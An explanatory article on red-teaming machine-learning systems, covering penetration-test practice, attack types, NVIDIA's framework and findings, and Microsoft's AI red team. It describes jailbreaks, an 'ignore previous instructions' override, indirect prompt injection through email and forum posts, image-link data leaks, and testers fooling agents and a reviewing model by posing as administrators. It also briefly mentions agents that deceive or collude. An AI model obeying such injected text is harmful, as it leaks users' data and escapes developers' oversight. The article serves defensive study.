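# Red-teaming machine-learning systems for security flaws and for harm and abuse

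## What red-teaming a machine-learning system involves

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, as a real adversary would, so that the owner can fix its weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. The attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team. The practice comes from the military and from computer security. Since the late 2010s, companies and governments have also applied it to machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes more from patterns in data than from rules a programmer wrote. These systems can fail in ways that ordinary software cannot, and they can harm people even when they work as designed. Some organisations therefore combine security attackers and data scientists in a joint red team that looks for both security flaws and harm to people.

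### How a security test runs

The United States government defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The group aims to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences hold. This definition appears in the *red team* glossary entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards.

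The order of work is clearest in a penetration test, a permitted attack with a narrower scope than red-teaming. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) divides such a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before anyone touches the system, the testers and the owner write rules of engagement that set what the testers may attack, by which methods and at what hours, and what they must report. In the discovery phase, the testers collect names, network addresses and software versions, and check them against databases of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the flaws they suspect. A success confirms the flaw but often gives only partial access, so the testers use what they have gained to return to discovery and look for the next way in. Reporting runs alongside the other phases. The testers keep logs throughout,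 and at the end they write a report that describes each vulnerability, rates its risk and recommends a repair.

The information and access that testers start with depend on the adversary they imitate. Testers imitating an outsider may receive only a range of network addresses, while those imitating a disloyal employee receive an ordinary employee's access. In both cases the attacks are real and can disable a system. NIST therefore advises owners to consider testing a copy, but warns that a copy rarely matches the live system exactly, so testers can miss flaws.

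In *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, Harguess and Ward (2025), of the security firm Fire Mountain Labs, apply this practice to machine learning. They place penetration testing between two other kinds of test. A vulnerability assessment looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them. For example, the assessor might note that a company runs an outdated machine-learning library. A penetration tester would try to get in through that library to find out how much damage the flaw permits. A red team starts from an adversary's objective, such as stealing the company's model, and may take any route that the rules of engagement allow. It often works covertly, so the exercise also tests whether the defenders notice. Penetration testing and red-teaming overlap in places. NIST counts tricking employees as a common part of penetration testing, while Harguess and Ward mostly leave it to red teams.

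In one account, a red team testing a machine-learning system sets its objective and then reads whatever the owner has published about the system. Next it obtains the model or, if it can't, uses public data to train a substitute that behaves similarly. The substitute lets the team develop and refine an attack without alerting the defenders. The team then launches the attack on the live system or a staging copy and measures the effect. The result is often a matter of degree. An attack may cut a classifier's accuracy by 10% without breaking into anything, and the testers then have to judge whether that drop matters where the owner uses the classifier.

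Unlike a red team, a benchmark uses a fixed set of test items and a fixed scoring method, so a developer can use it to compare two models, or one model before and after a change. Members of a red team read each response and use it to choose their next attempt. They can find a failure that nobody had thought to list, but two teams may report different findings on the same system, and a team's failure to find any flaws is only weak evidence that there are none.

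Red-team datasets fall between the two. They are collections of prompts that people or models wrote to provoke failures, and developers run them against one model after another. AdvBench, from 2023, contains 500 such prompts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who make or evaluate these datasets. They argue that the choice of prompts determines in advance what will count as harm. They also note that most of the datasets are in English and that institutions in the Global North made the great majority of them.

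### The parts of a machine-learning system

An email provider's spam filter has the main parts of a machine-learning system that matter for red-teaming. The data are past messages, each labeled by whether a user marked it as spam. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, a little at a time, until the filter's predictions mostly agree with the labels. The model is the resulting set of numbers, which the filter uses to calculate the probability that a message is spam. Ordinary software around the model stores the data, runs the model, answers queries from other programs through an interface (an API) and moves suspect mail to a folder.

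A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, has the same parts on a larger scale. Its data are mostly text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, then to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The surrounding software may give it standing instructions from the company that deploys it, and tools for searching the web or sending email.

A technical vulnerability is a flaw in the software surrounding the model. Harguess and Ward mention an outdated open-source library and a management page without a proper login, both of which a security tester would look for in any company. A model vulnerability is a weakness in the model's trained parameters. Engineers can usually patch a library in a known way, but fixing a model may require retraining it or adding a filter around it, and neither is sure to remove the weakness. Testing also differs because ordinary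 software tends to fail the same way each time, while a model's output can vary between runs, so one attempt isn't enough to estimate how often an attack works.

### Attacks on the model

The names of these attacks come from research papers and vary between authors. In March 2025, NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy intended to give the field a common language.

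In *evasion*, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives the wrong output. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier label it a speed-limit sign, although a human driver still sees a stop sign. The attacker finds the alteration by making a small change, checking whether the model's confidence in the right answer falls, keeping the change if it does, and repeating.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, in the training data. A spammer might open thousands of accounts and mark his own messages as legitimate. Once the provider retrains its filter on those labels, the filter lets his messages through.

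*Extraction*, or model stealing, is the copying of a model through its own interface. The attacker sends many queries, records the answers, and trains a second model on the pairs until it behaves like the original. Harguess and Ward describe an interface with no limit on the number of queries. A scanner might list the missing limit as a minor technical vulnerability, but it lets an attacker copy the model.

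Two further attacks threaten the privacy of people whose records were used in training. *Inversion* reconstructs something about the training data from the model's outputs. With a face-recognition model, an attacker can start with a random image and adjust it until the model identifies it as a certain person with high confidence. The resulting image may resemble that person's face. *Membership inference* reveals only whether a given record was in the training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. An attacker who has someone's medical record can submit it to a model that an HIV clinic trained on its patients' records, and unusually high confidence suggests that the person was a patient there.

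Language models introduced attacks that require only text. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character in a novel who explains how to launder money. In *direct prompt injection*, the user types an instruction that overrides those of the company that built the application. For example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and print its confidential pricing rules. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email. When the recipient asks an assistant to summarise the inbox, the assistant reads the instruction and forwards private mail to the attacker. This is possible because instructions and material to be read reach the model as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them.

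Harguess and Ward treat jailbreaking and prompt injection as a single tactic, and the same wording can work for both. They are still worth distinguishing because the victims differ. A user who jailbreaks a model is acting against the developer's rules. Indirect injection harms the user, who often doesn't notice.

### Harm and abuse

A harm-and-abuse scenario describes a situation in which a system hurts someone or someone misuses it, whether or not anyone breaks into software. A useful scenario identifies who acts, how the system responds, and who is harmed.

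Abuse involves an adversary who uses the system to cause harm, and it doesn't require a software flaw. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot for a hundred versions of a letter from a bank, each in the style of a different region. A chatbot that writes them well is working as its makers intended, so a security tester with a list of software flaws would find nothing to record. Sometimes the fraudster needs a jailbreak first, and then a single finding documents both a model vulnerability and an abuse.

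Harm can also occur without an attacker. A user in distress might ask for advice and receive encouragement to hurt himself. The person harmed doesn't have to be a user. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) cites the discovery by Ziad Obermeyer and others of racial bias in a widely used algorithm that affected millions of patients. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. An exercise that only imitates attackers can miss these cases entirely.

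Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace that blind spot to the origins of red-teaming. Security people learned to think of a threat as a hostile person, and testers of language models adopted the habit, so they look for clever malicious prompts and give less attention to who the user is and the setting of the conversation. The warning is fair, but attackers' skills can still help find everyday harm, since someone practised in asking how a system could go wrong can ask that about a frightened teenager as well as about a thief. The team also needs people who know something about the users at risk, such as frightened teenagers.

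Software engineers had worked on a related problem long before. They commonly plan a program by writing use cases, short descriptions of what a user does and how the program responds. In 1999 John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed the abuse case, which describes an interaction whose result is harmful. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl followed with the misuse case, which puts a hostile actor and his goals on the same diagram as legitimate users, so that designers can see which functions he threatens and which countermeasures would stop him. Both methods were meant to produce security requirements at the design stage, before there is a program to attack, but their form (an actor, an interaction and a bad result) is close to that of a harm-and-abuse scenario.

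### The shared reference works

Security teams can compare their findings because they share a handful of public catalogues. ATT&CK, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how real intruders behave. It sorts their behaviour into tactics (the stages or aims of an attack, such as gaining a first foothold) and techniques (the methods used to achieve each aim, such as sending a forged email). The exact steps a particular group takes are its procedures, and security people call the three TTPs for short. ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart for attacks on AI systems, with entries such as poisoning training data and copying a model through its interface.

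The other catalogues cover flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw in a specific product its own identifier. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is the flaw in the logging library Log4j that had companies around the world searching for affected machines in December 2021. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of flaw independently of any product. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program lets a user's text run as a database command.

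CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. The scorer answers set questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how a successful attack affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and their data. A published formula turns the answers into a basic score, and 9.0 or higher counts as critical. The Log4j flaw scored 10. The questions behind the basic score work well for a stolen database, but they don't cover harm to a user whom a chatbot has insulted or encouraged to stop eating.

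### How the term reached AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century Prussian army table-top war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. According to the paper, the National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, using independent teams to play the attacker against classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001, government agencies used red teams more widely, partly to make analysts question the assumptions of those around them.

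Brundage, Avin and colleagues made a prominent call to bring red-teaming to AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. They wanted AI developers to prioritize extensive red-teaming for safety issues as well as security flaws, and thought it especially suitable for cyberattacks that use AI and attacks on machine-learning models. They observed that researchers had published many papers on the weaknesses of models, but that systematic testing of deployed systems had barely begun. Their report covered only deliberate harm, not unintended effects such as biased algorithms.

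In the 2020 paper, Brundage and a largely different group of co-authors recommended that every organisation developing AI run red-team exercises and share its methods. This time they included inadvertent failures as well as deliberate misuse among the risks that developers fail to foresee. Few AI developers, they wrote, had expertise in attacks on models or in working out who might attack a system and how. They proposed a community of professionals from different organisations, but worried that it might settle on one way of testing and so give false confidence. Some companies already had dedicated teams, including Microsoft, which had had one since 2018.

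After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the term "red-teaming" spread well beyond security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Governments also adopted the term, in a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) and in connection with the European Union's AI Act. In this newer use, red-teaming often means talking to a language model to get it to produce false or harmful text, and many of the people who do it have no experience breaking into networks.

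Majumdar and colleagues object that most red-teaming tests only the model. A tester who types hostile prompts into a chatbot learns what text it can produce, but not what happens once a company connects it to customer records, or whether the company needed a chatbot there at all. They want red teams to start when someone first proposes the system and continue until its owner retires it, with lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the field of use working alongside engineers. That is a lot to ask of a test with a budget and a deadline, and it broadens the term to include most of what others call risk management. But it is hard to dispute their narrower point that a model's behaviour in a chat window is poor evidence about the product around it.

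## NVIDIA's framework for security flaws, model flaws, and harm and abuse

NVIDIA designs the chips used to train most large AI models, and it also releases its own models and software. Its AI red team tests machine-learning systems before they go into use. In a blog post introducing the team, NVIDIA describes its members as data scientists and offensive security professionals (people whose job is to break into systems) and explains the framework they use to plan assessments and organize the results. NVIDIA was already teaching from this framework in 2023. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red-teaming examines only the model. NVIDIA's framework also covers the servers and networks around the model and every stage of its development.

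### Risks, stages and phases

The framework is a large layered diagram. The top layer is governance, risk and compliance, the part of a company that sets security requirements and checks that staff meet them. NVIDIA's red team belongs to information security, so it looks for three kinds of risk relevant to this layer. *Technical risk* is the chance that a technical flaw lets someone compromise a machine-learning system. *Reputational risk* is the chance that a model's performance or behaviour reflects badly on the company, which NVIDIA says could include releasing a model with a broad effect on society. *Compliance risk* is the chance that the system breaks a law or an industry rule, such as the European Union's data-protection regulation, and the company pays a fine or loses business.

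NVIDIA compares the three risks to coloured lenses on one light, because each gives a different view of the same system. The risks can also add up. For example, if a thief gets in through a technical flaw, the news may damage the company's reputation, and the law may require it to report the breach and pay a fine.

The bottom of the diagram shows the eight stages of model development: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end-of-life. Each stage depends on the one before it, so damage at one stage spreads to later ones. For example, someone who changes files in a data store can alter the model that engineers later train on them, and the evaluation may not reveal the change if the test data come from the same store.

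The framework's methodology has four assessment phases:

| Phase | What the testers look for | Who has the skills, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information about the system and ways to reach it, using techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS | Security attackers |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Flaws in ordinary software and its configuration | Security attackers |
| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, inversion, membership inference and poisoning | Machine-learning researchers |
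| Harm and abuse | Malicious uses of the model, bias, and a poor match between the model and the place where people use it | Responsible-AI teams |

The diagram also includes the software tools, the company's internal network and the internet. This lets testers record where a problem occurs as well as what it is, and see which neighbouring parts it affects.

NVIDIA gives the example of a prompt injection against an application that passes a language model's output to exec or eval, two Python functions that run text as code. An attacker who can steer the output can run commands on the server. The problem belongs under model vulnerabilities, because the model follows hostile text, and under technical vulnerabilities, because the application runs whatever the model outputs. Recording both helps because the application's developers can check the input or stop running the output, even if researchers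 never make the model resistant to prompt injection.

A company can also use the stages to decide where to put barriers. Researchers often save models as pickles, a Python file format that can run hidden commands when a program opens the file. A company could allow pickles during development and require engineers to convert every model to a safer format before deployment. NVIDIA concedes that avoiding pickles entirely would be better, but says that security often involves compromise. It takes the same view of MLflow and TensorBoard, two common development tools that don't require a login by default. Teams may keep using them if they know this and set network rules that block unauthorized users.

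### Dividing and combining the work

A company could hand each phase to a different team, and NVIDIA accepts that arrangement as long as all the results go into the same framework. It prefers to have the skills on the same team or on adjacent ones. Its reason is that people learn from each other: its security attackers now appear on academic papers, and its data scientists receive CVEs for flaws in software. NVIDIA calls the gain in learning and effectiveness "undeniable", but it offers no comparison with separate teams. The prompt-injection example supports the preference better, because a specialist in either half of that problem could easily miss the other. (Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have since argued for merging such teams in general.)

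The slides for Lynch and Harang's (2025) conference talk, *From Prompts to Pwns*, name ten people on the team. Some members combine the skills. According to their NVIDIA profiles, Becca Lynch is an offensive security researcher who has a master's degree in data science and once built models to detect anomalies, and Leon Derczynski is a professor of natural language processing who leads the development of garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses.

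NVIDIA gives two reasons for including harm and abuse in its security framework, though it admits that the subject is foreign to many security people. First, technical staff start to consider such scenarios while they assess a system. For example, a tester who has found a way into a face-recognition service might ask what a stalker could do with it. Second, ethics teams gain access to tools and expertise. An ethicist who suspects that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English could use the security testers' software to send thousands of prompts and compare the answers.

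Both reasons are sensible, but reminding a network specialist to think about harm doesn't teach them what a person with an eating disorder might ask a chatbot.

NVIDIA's own teaching focused mostly on attacks. At Black Hat USA 2023, a large security conference, NVIDIA taught security professionals a two-day course with about 200 slides and more than 20 notebooks, which combine explanations with runnable code. The course taught a basic methodology derived from the framework. It had modules on evasion, extraction, inversion, membership inference and poisoning, and others on assessments and on language models, but none devoted to harm and abuse. NVIDIA reported that most students were only beginning to work on machine-learning security, and that many asked how likely attacks on models were and what effect they would have.

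### Three scenarios worked through

NVIDIA suggests that companies practise with tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident without touching a system. It lists seven incidents and some questions to ask about each: whether a technical vulnerability caused it, whether it affects any machine-learning process, who is responsible for the models, and whether those people would know if someone had changed them. NVIDIA doesn't provide answers, so those below follow from the framework's phases and division of skills.

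In one scenario, a company has put a Flask server on the open internet with debugging switched on. Flask is a Python toolkit for small web services. Its debugging features help programmers trace errors, but they can also let a stranger read the program's code and run commands. The server hosts a model that processes health data covered by HIPAA, the US medical privacy law.

Security staff would lead this investigation, checking whether outsiders found the server and how far they could have gone from it. A data scientist would also be needed, because an intruder could have copied the model, replaced it, or queried it to learn whose records were in the training data. The engineers who run the server would immediately turn off debugging and take the server off the public internet. The model's owners would then compare the running copy with one they trust. This case combines all three risks.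 The open server is a technical risk, and if someone has read the records, the company may have to notify patients and regulators and may face fines, and the news coverage will hurt its reputation.

In another scenario, which has no obvious category, someone consistently gets past a system's content filters even though the models are accurate and up to date. Security staff would check whether every request passes through the filter. Machine-learning researchers would check whether certain wordings get past it, which is a form of evasion. Responsible-AI staff would read what the person obtained, because a string of swear words matters much less than a hundred threatening messages to a former girlfriend.

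Who fixes a problem depends on its cause. If the company's mobile app sends requests by a route that skips the filter, the app's developers close the route. If an odd spelling defeats the filter's classifier, the people who train the classifier have to improve it. If the filter works as designed but its rules never covered advice on extreme dieting, the responsible-AI team has to rewrite the rules.

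The cause also affects how the company can record the flaw. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, notes that hostile prompts, poisoned training data and data leaks look like vulnerabilities but don't meet the CVE catalogue's definition. By that reasoning, a flaw in a product's code that lets users bypass the filter could receive a CVE identifier, but a classifier's failure to recognise odd spellings could not. The main risk in this scenario is reputational. There is also a compliance risk if the output is illegal, and a technical risk if another program acts on it.

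In the remaining scenario, a model performs worse than it should in certain regions, without any attacker. The developers may have missed this because they looked at average accuracy. Suppose the model is right 68% of the time in a region with a tenth of the users, and 98% of the time everywhere else. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which looks fine in an evaluation report.

Data scientists and responsible-AI staff would investigate together, comparing results by region and looking for gaps in the training data. Security staff would have a smaller role, ruling out poisoning and an outdated copy of the model on the region's servers. If the data are at fault, the owners of the data and the model would have to collect more examples and retrain, or tell customers not to use the model in that region. There may be no technical risk, but there is a reputational risk, and also a compliance risk if most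 of the region's residents belong to a group that discrimination law protects.

### What the framework leaves open

According to NVIDIA, its methodology "does not prescribe behaviors or processes" and only organises them, so these exercises take some work. It doesn't specify how many attempts a tester should make, what a report must contain or how quickly someone must repair a flaw. A company that already has such rules can therefore adopt the framework easily, but two companies could use it and do very different work. Microsoft's red team, by comparison, has a fixed set of fields for describing each finding.

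The framework also lacks a severity scale, so it can't help a manager choose between repairing the debug server and retraining the regional model. NVIDIA (2022) does use a scale, CVSS, for security flaws in its products, but reserves the right to depart from the score when it misses something important. CVSS would give the debug server a high score, but it has nothing to measure in the regional model if nobody has attacked it.

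NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader scale. It first gives each product a level from 1 to 5, which is the highest of its ratings for intended use, capabilities and how independently it acts. An entertainment product with simple capabilities gets level 1, and a healthcare product gets at least level 3. At the lower levels, engineers document their own results. A level 4 product needs approval from the leader of a business unit, and a level 5 product needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

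They then score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, so the result lies between 1 and 64. A frequent, permanent, sudden hazard that is hard to notice and strikes at random gets the maximum. (The document's sample entry, a disinformation hazard with a score of 49, must come from somewhere else, because no combination of these values gives 49.)

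The formula treats duration and speed of onset as severity, and has no factor for how badly the hazard hurts anyone. Suppose the regional model's errors are frequent (4), permanent (2), gradual (0.5), hard to detect (1) and localised (0.5). The score is 4 × 2.5 × 1.5, or 15, whether the model recommends films or reads chest X-rays. The product's level makes up for some of this, since healthcare starts higher than entertainment. But if the same errors affected users everywhere at random, the last value would rise from 0.5 to 2 and the score would double to 30. Localised errors may well be easier for an engineer to predict and contain, but concentrating errors in one region is unjust to the people there.

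Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, start from harm to users instead. They study AI agents, in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search or email. They think CVSS is suitable for security vulnerabilities in an AI system but insufficient for user harm, because a small flaw in one component can grow into a large harm as the agent acts on it. They also connect security failures to the harms that follow. For example, someone who plants false entries in an agent's memory can cause it to make unsafe decisions later. Some of the harms they list involve no attacker, such as when an agent plans a user's day "efficiently" by cancelling a doctor's appointment.

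Even so, their ranking puts ordinary content-safety problems and biased output in the low-impact group, and critical cases of either in the medium-impact group. The high-impact group consists mainly of compromised databases, stolen permissions and agents that deceive or collude. That ranking suits a company deciding whether an agent is ready for business use, but a job applicant rejected by a biased agent would probably rank bias higher.

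### Harm to the company and harm to people

The same difficulty affects reputational risk, the introductory framework's most important category for harm. It describes damage to the company rather than to the people affected. Ghosh and colleagues mention an agent that sorts résumés and rejects applicants from a protected minority. If no one outside the company notices, the applicants lose jobs they could have had but the company's reputation stays intact. A chatbot that writes a rude poem about its own maker can embarrass the company for a week without hurting anybody, yet a team that ranked its findings by reputational risk would put the poem first. Compliance risk helps where the discrimination is illegal, but it too measures the company's fines rather than the applicants' losses.

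One practical argument for this wording is that executives already have budgets and procedures for reputational risk, so a tester who describes biased output in those terms may get it fixed sooner than one who appeals to fairness. The argument is weaker for harms that don't become public. For example, people in a region where a model works badly may have nothing to compare it with, so they may never complain.

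NVIDIA goes further than many security teams. Its harm-and-abuse phase explicitly covers bias, whether intended or not, and models that don't reflect the places where people use them. The 2018 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues left out unintended harm. NVIDIA also includes broad societal impact among the things a security team should report, though it lists this under reputation. A company could keep the whole framework and fill the gap by adding a field that records who gets hurt and how badly.

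### What counts as red-teaming a language model

By 2025 NVIDIA had a separate account of red-teaming for language models, based on an interview study. In that study, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) asked dozens of people who attack these models what they do and why. The interviewees included security professionals, scientists, hobbyists and artists, and several did it mostly for fun.

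NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (2025) lists five traits from the study. Red-teaming is limit-seeking, meaning that people look for the limits of what a system will do. It is never malicious. It is manual, although software can help. It is a team effort, in which people borrow each other's prompts and techniques. Finally, people bring an "alchemist mindset" to it, giving up on explaining the model and trying things to see what happens. For example, a tester who senses that a model is about to refuse may start a fresh conversation from a slightly different angle.

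These traits describe how a group of practitioners saw their work, and some define red-teaming better than others. Motive separates a red-teamer from a criminal, but both may type the same prompt, so a developer reading the logs can't tell them apart by technique. The claim that the work is manual is already harder to defend, because Garak automatically tests models for more than 120 categories of weakness, many of which people first found by hand, and Ghosh and colleagues use AI agents to generate attacks. NVIDIA responds that stored attacks only find known weaknesses, and that developers can train a model to pass a public test without making it secure. For NVIDIA, one failure is enough to show that a failure is possible, so finding a new attack matters more than repeating an old one. That is a good rule for discovery, but a company choosing what to fix also needs to know whether an attack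 works once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

The post then divides red-teaming of language models into two areas. *Security red-teaming* tests whether attacks can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the model or the system around it. People with a security background usually judge how serious those findings are. *Content-based red-teaming* tests whether hostile prompting can make a model break rules for its behaviour, such as by producing bigoted text or dangerous instructions, or by making promises on its owner's behalf. Testers typically need an ethics team, lawyers or other specialists to judge the impact of these findings. This divides the labour more clearly than the earlier framework does. The post adds that, as a rough guide to severity, a harm that appears after one short sentence is often more worrying than one that takes long manipulation to produce.

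The definition is also narrower than the framework because it covers vulnerabilities and behaviours that threaten the *systems* that run or use a model, and doesn't mention people. NVIDIA also assumes "adversarial manipulation" in its definition of content-based testing. The model that performs badly in one region, with nobody manipulating it, falls outside both areas, although the framework's harm-and-abuse phase included it.

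### What the team finds now

The AI red team's public findings since 2024 are almost entirely about security. At a conference that year, Richard Harang, NVIDIA's principal security architect for AI, named two leading problems in applications built on language models: indirect prompt injection and insecure plugins, the add-ons that connect a model to other software (TechTarget, *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs*, 2024).

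In October 2025 NVIDIA reported the three most significant findings from its assessments of dozens of applications. The first was that developers were still running code written by a model without isolating it properly, which is the exec and eval problem from the framework's introduction. NVIDIA counts this among the most serious issues it sees. It recommends that the application match the model's answer to a short list of permitted actions, or run the code in a sandbox, a closed environment from which the code can't reach anything valuable.

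The report's next finding concerned retrieval, in which an application looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Some applications ignored the permissions on the original documents, so an employee could ask a chatbot about a file he wasn't allowed to open. Others let too many people add material, which permits indirect prompt injection. This is hard to prevent when the material is a user's email, because the user wants the assistant to read the inbox.

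The last of the three was a leak through images and links. An attacker's hidden instruction makes the model include an image whose web address contains private text from the conversation. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server as part of the address. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had described the trick in mid-2023, and the team was still finding it more than two years later.

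NVIDIA's newer *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* (2025) divides an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. In its running example, an attacker hides an instruction in a post on a public forum. An application copies the post into its database, and the instruction takes effect when another user asks about the same topic. Defenders can interrupt the attack at each stage, for instance by cleaning forum posts before storing them or blocking connections to unknown servers. This framework is more useful than the earlier one for following a single attack from start to finish, but every stage involves an attacker, and none covers harm and abuse.

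The latest findings come from NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026 after six months of assessments. The agents that the team exploited typically shared four failures. The most common was that anyone on the company's internal network could give orders to an agent that held one employee's credentials. Many agents also had tools that could run any command, unrestricted internet access, and stored passwords or access keys that they could read. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each failure, so the order is the team's judgment rather than a measurement.

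Instructions telling the model to behave safely gave little protection. The testers often said that they were administrators or were debugging the system, and the agent did as they asked. In other cases they began with harmless requests and worked up to the secret over several exchanges. A second model reviewing the first one's actions could be fooled as well. NVIDIA therefore recommends controls outside the model's reach, such as strictly limiting who may use the agent and blocking all outgoing network connections except those on an approved list. The testers found that agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack.

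These reports of findings no longer include harm and abuse as a category. The flaws do hurt people, since a leaked inbox is a loss of privacy, but none of the findings concerns bias, encouragement of self-harm or a model that serves one group badly. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists sixteen posts from December 2024 to July 2026. Only *Defining LLM Red Teaming* addresses harmful content, and the titles and summaries of the others concern security or engineering.

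The red team that first put security and harm in one framework now publishes mainly on security, but this doesn't show that NVIDIA stopped testing for harm. The 2025 definition mentions a separate LLM red team alongside the AI red team, and both contribute to decisions about releasing a model. NVIDIA's security policy also bars sharing internal security test findings with outsiders, so the blog posts give only a selection. Some of the testing for harmful content is published elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues, none of whom is among the ten people on Lynch and Harang's list, ran about 5,200 security tests and 4,400 content-safety tests on one of NVIDIA's research agents.

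## Microsoft's AI red team and five of its operations

At Microsoft, one red team tests for both security flaws and harmful output, and it records both kinds of finding in the same form. Microsoft set up the team in 2018 with specialists from several disciplines. At first they looked mainly for ordinary software flaws and inputs that would fool classifiers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the team's later work and describes five operations in some detail.

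### From classifiers to copilots

In 2021 the team mostly tested the security of applications. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, the first of the assistants it calls copilots. A copilot connects a language model to other software, such as a mailbox or a database, so the model's mistakes can have effects outside the chat window. The team devoted a growing share of its operations to testing for responsible-AI harms, Microsoft's term for harmful output such as hate speech, stereotyping or encouragement of self-harm.

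By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three quarters of the products were built around a model, so Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that most AI red-teaming tests only the model doesn't apply to this team.

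Much of the work was recent, with 67 operations in 2024 alone, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The number passed 100 the next year, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). These counts show how fast demand grew, but they give little indication of how thorough each operation was.

The broader remit also changed what the team meant by red-teaming. Pete Bryan, one of its leads, described conventional red-teaming as a double-blind exercise that imitates real adversaries with mature tools. In *AIRT Wrapped*, Bryan (2024) said that AI red-teaming has come to include tests for a wide range of harms. A guest on a Microsoft podcast (2024) described the scope of the company's AI safety group even more broadly: "If it involves AI, and someone or something can get hurt, it's in scope."

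### How the team records a finding

The scheme has five parts:

- The *system* is the model or application under test.
- The *actor* is the person the testers imitate.
- The *TTPs* are the stages, methods and exact steps of the attack. The team matches them to entries in the ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues where it can.
- The *weakness* is what made the failure possible.
- The *impact* is the damage that follows.

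Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a copilot that summarises a user's email. A scammer, the actor, sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction that makes the copilot show the user a malicious link. The technique is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. The weakness is that language models often can't distinguish their instructions from the material they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or send the user's data to the scammer.

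Separating the weakness from the impact helps a team that handles both security and harm, because the same hidden instruction could make the copilot leak a contract or insult the user. If two teams kept separate records, one might record a data leak and the other offensive content, and neither would see that the weakness was the same.

In Microsoft's scheme, the actor may be an attacker or an ordinary user. The scheme therefore covers a person who asks an innocent question and receives a harmful answer, which NVIDIA's 2025 definition of content-based red-teaming does not. This partly addresses Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' criticism that red teams look only for hostile people.

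Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it than when an attacker obtains it. Someone who asks for homework help and receives a slur didn't want it, unlike someone who spent an hour getting the chatbot to write one. They observe that most AI safety research nevertheless assumes an adversary.

The scheme has no separate field for how often a failure occurs or how severe it is, though Microsoft has a severity table for reports from outsiders. The lack of a frequency field matters little for an ordinary software flaw but a great deal for some of the harms the team tests for.

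### Starting from the impact

Impact comes last in the scheme, but the team starts there when it plans an operation. The testers first ask what damage the system could do in the real world, then work backwards to how someone might cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attacks.

Suppose testers are worried that an assistant that reads a company's mail could leak salary data. To do so, the assistant must be able to open a file containing salaries, someone must be able to influence what it does, and it must have a way to send information out. The testers can check for each of these in turn. If the assistant can't open the salary files, they can move on to another impact, whereas a tester working through a list of jailbreaks might spend a week on prompts that can't cause the leak.

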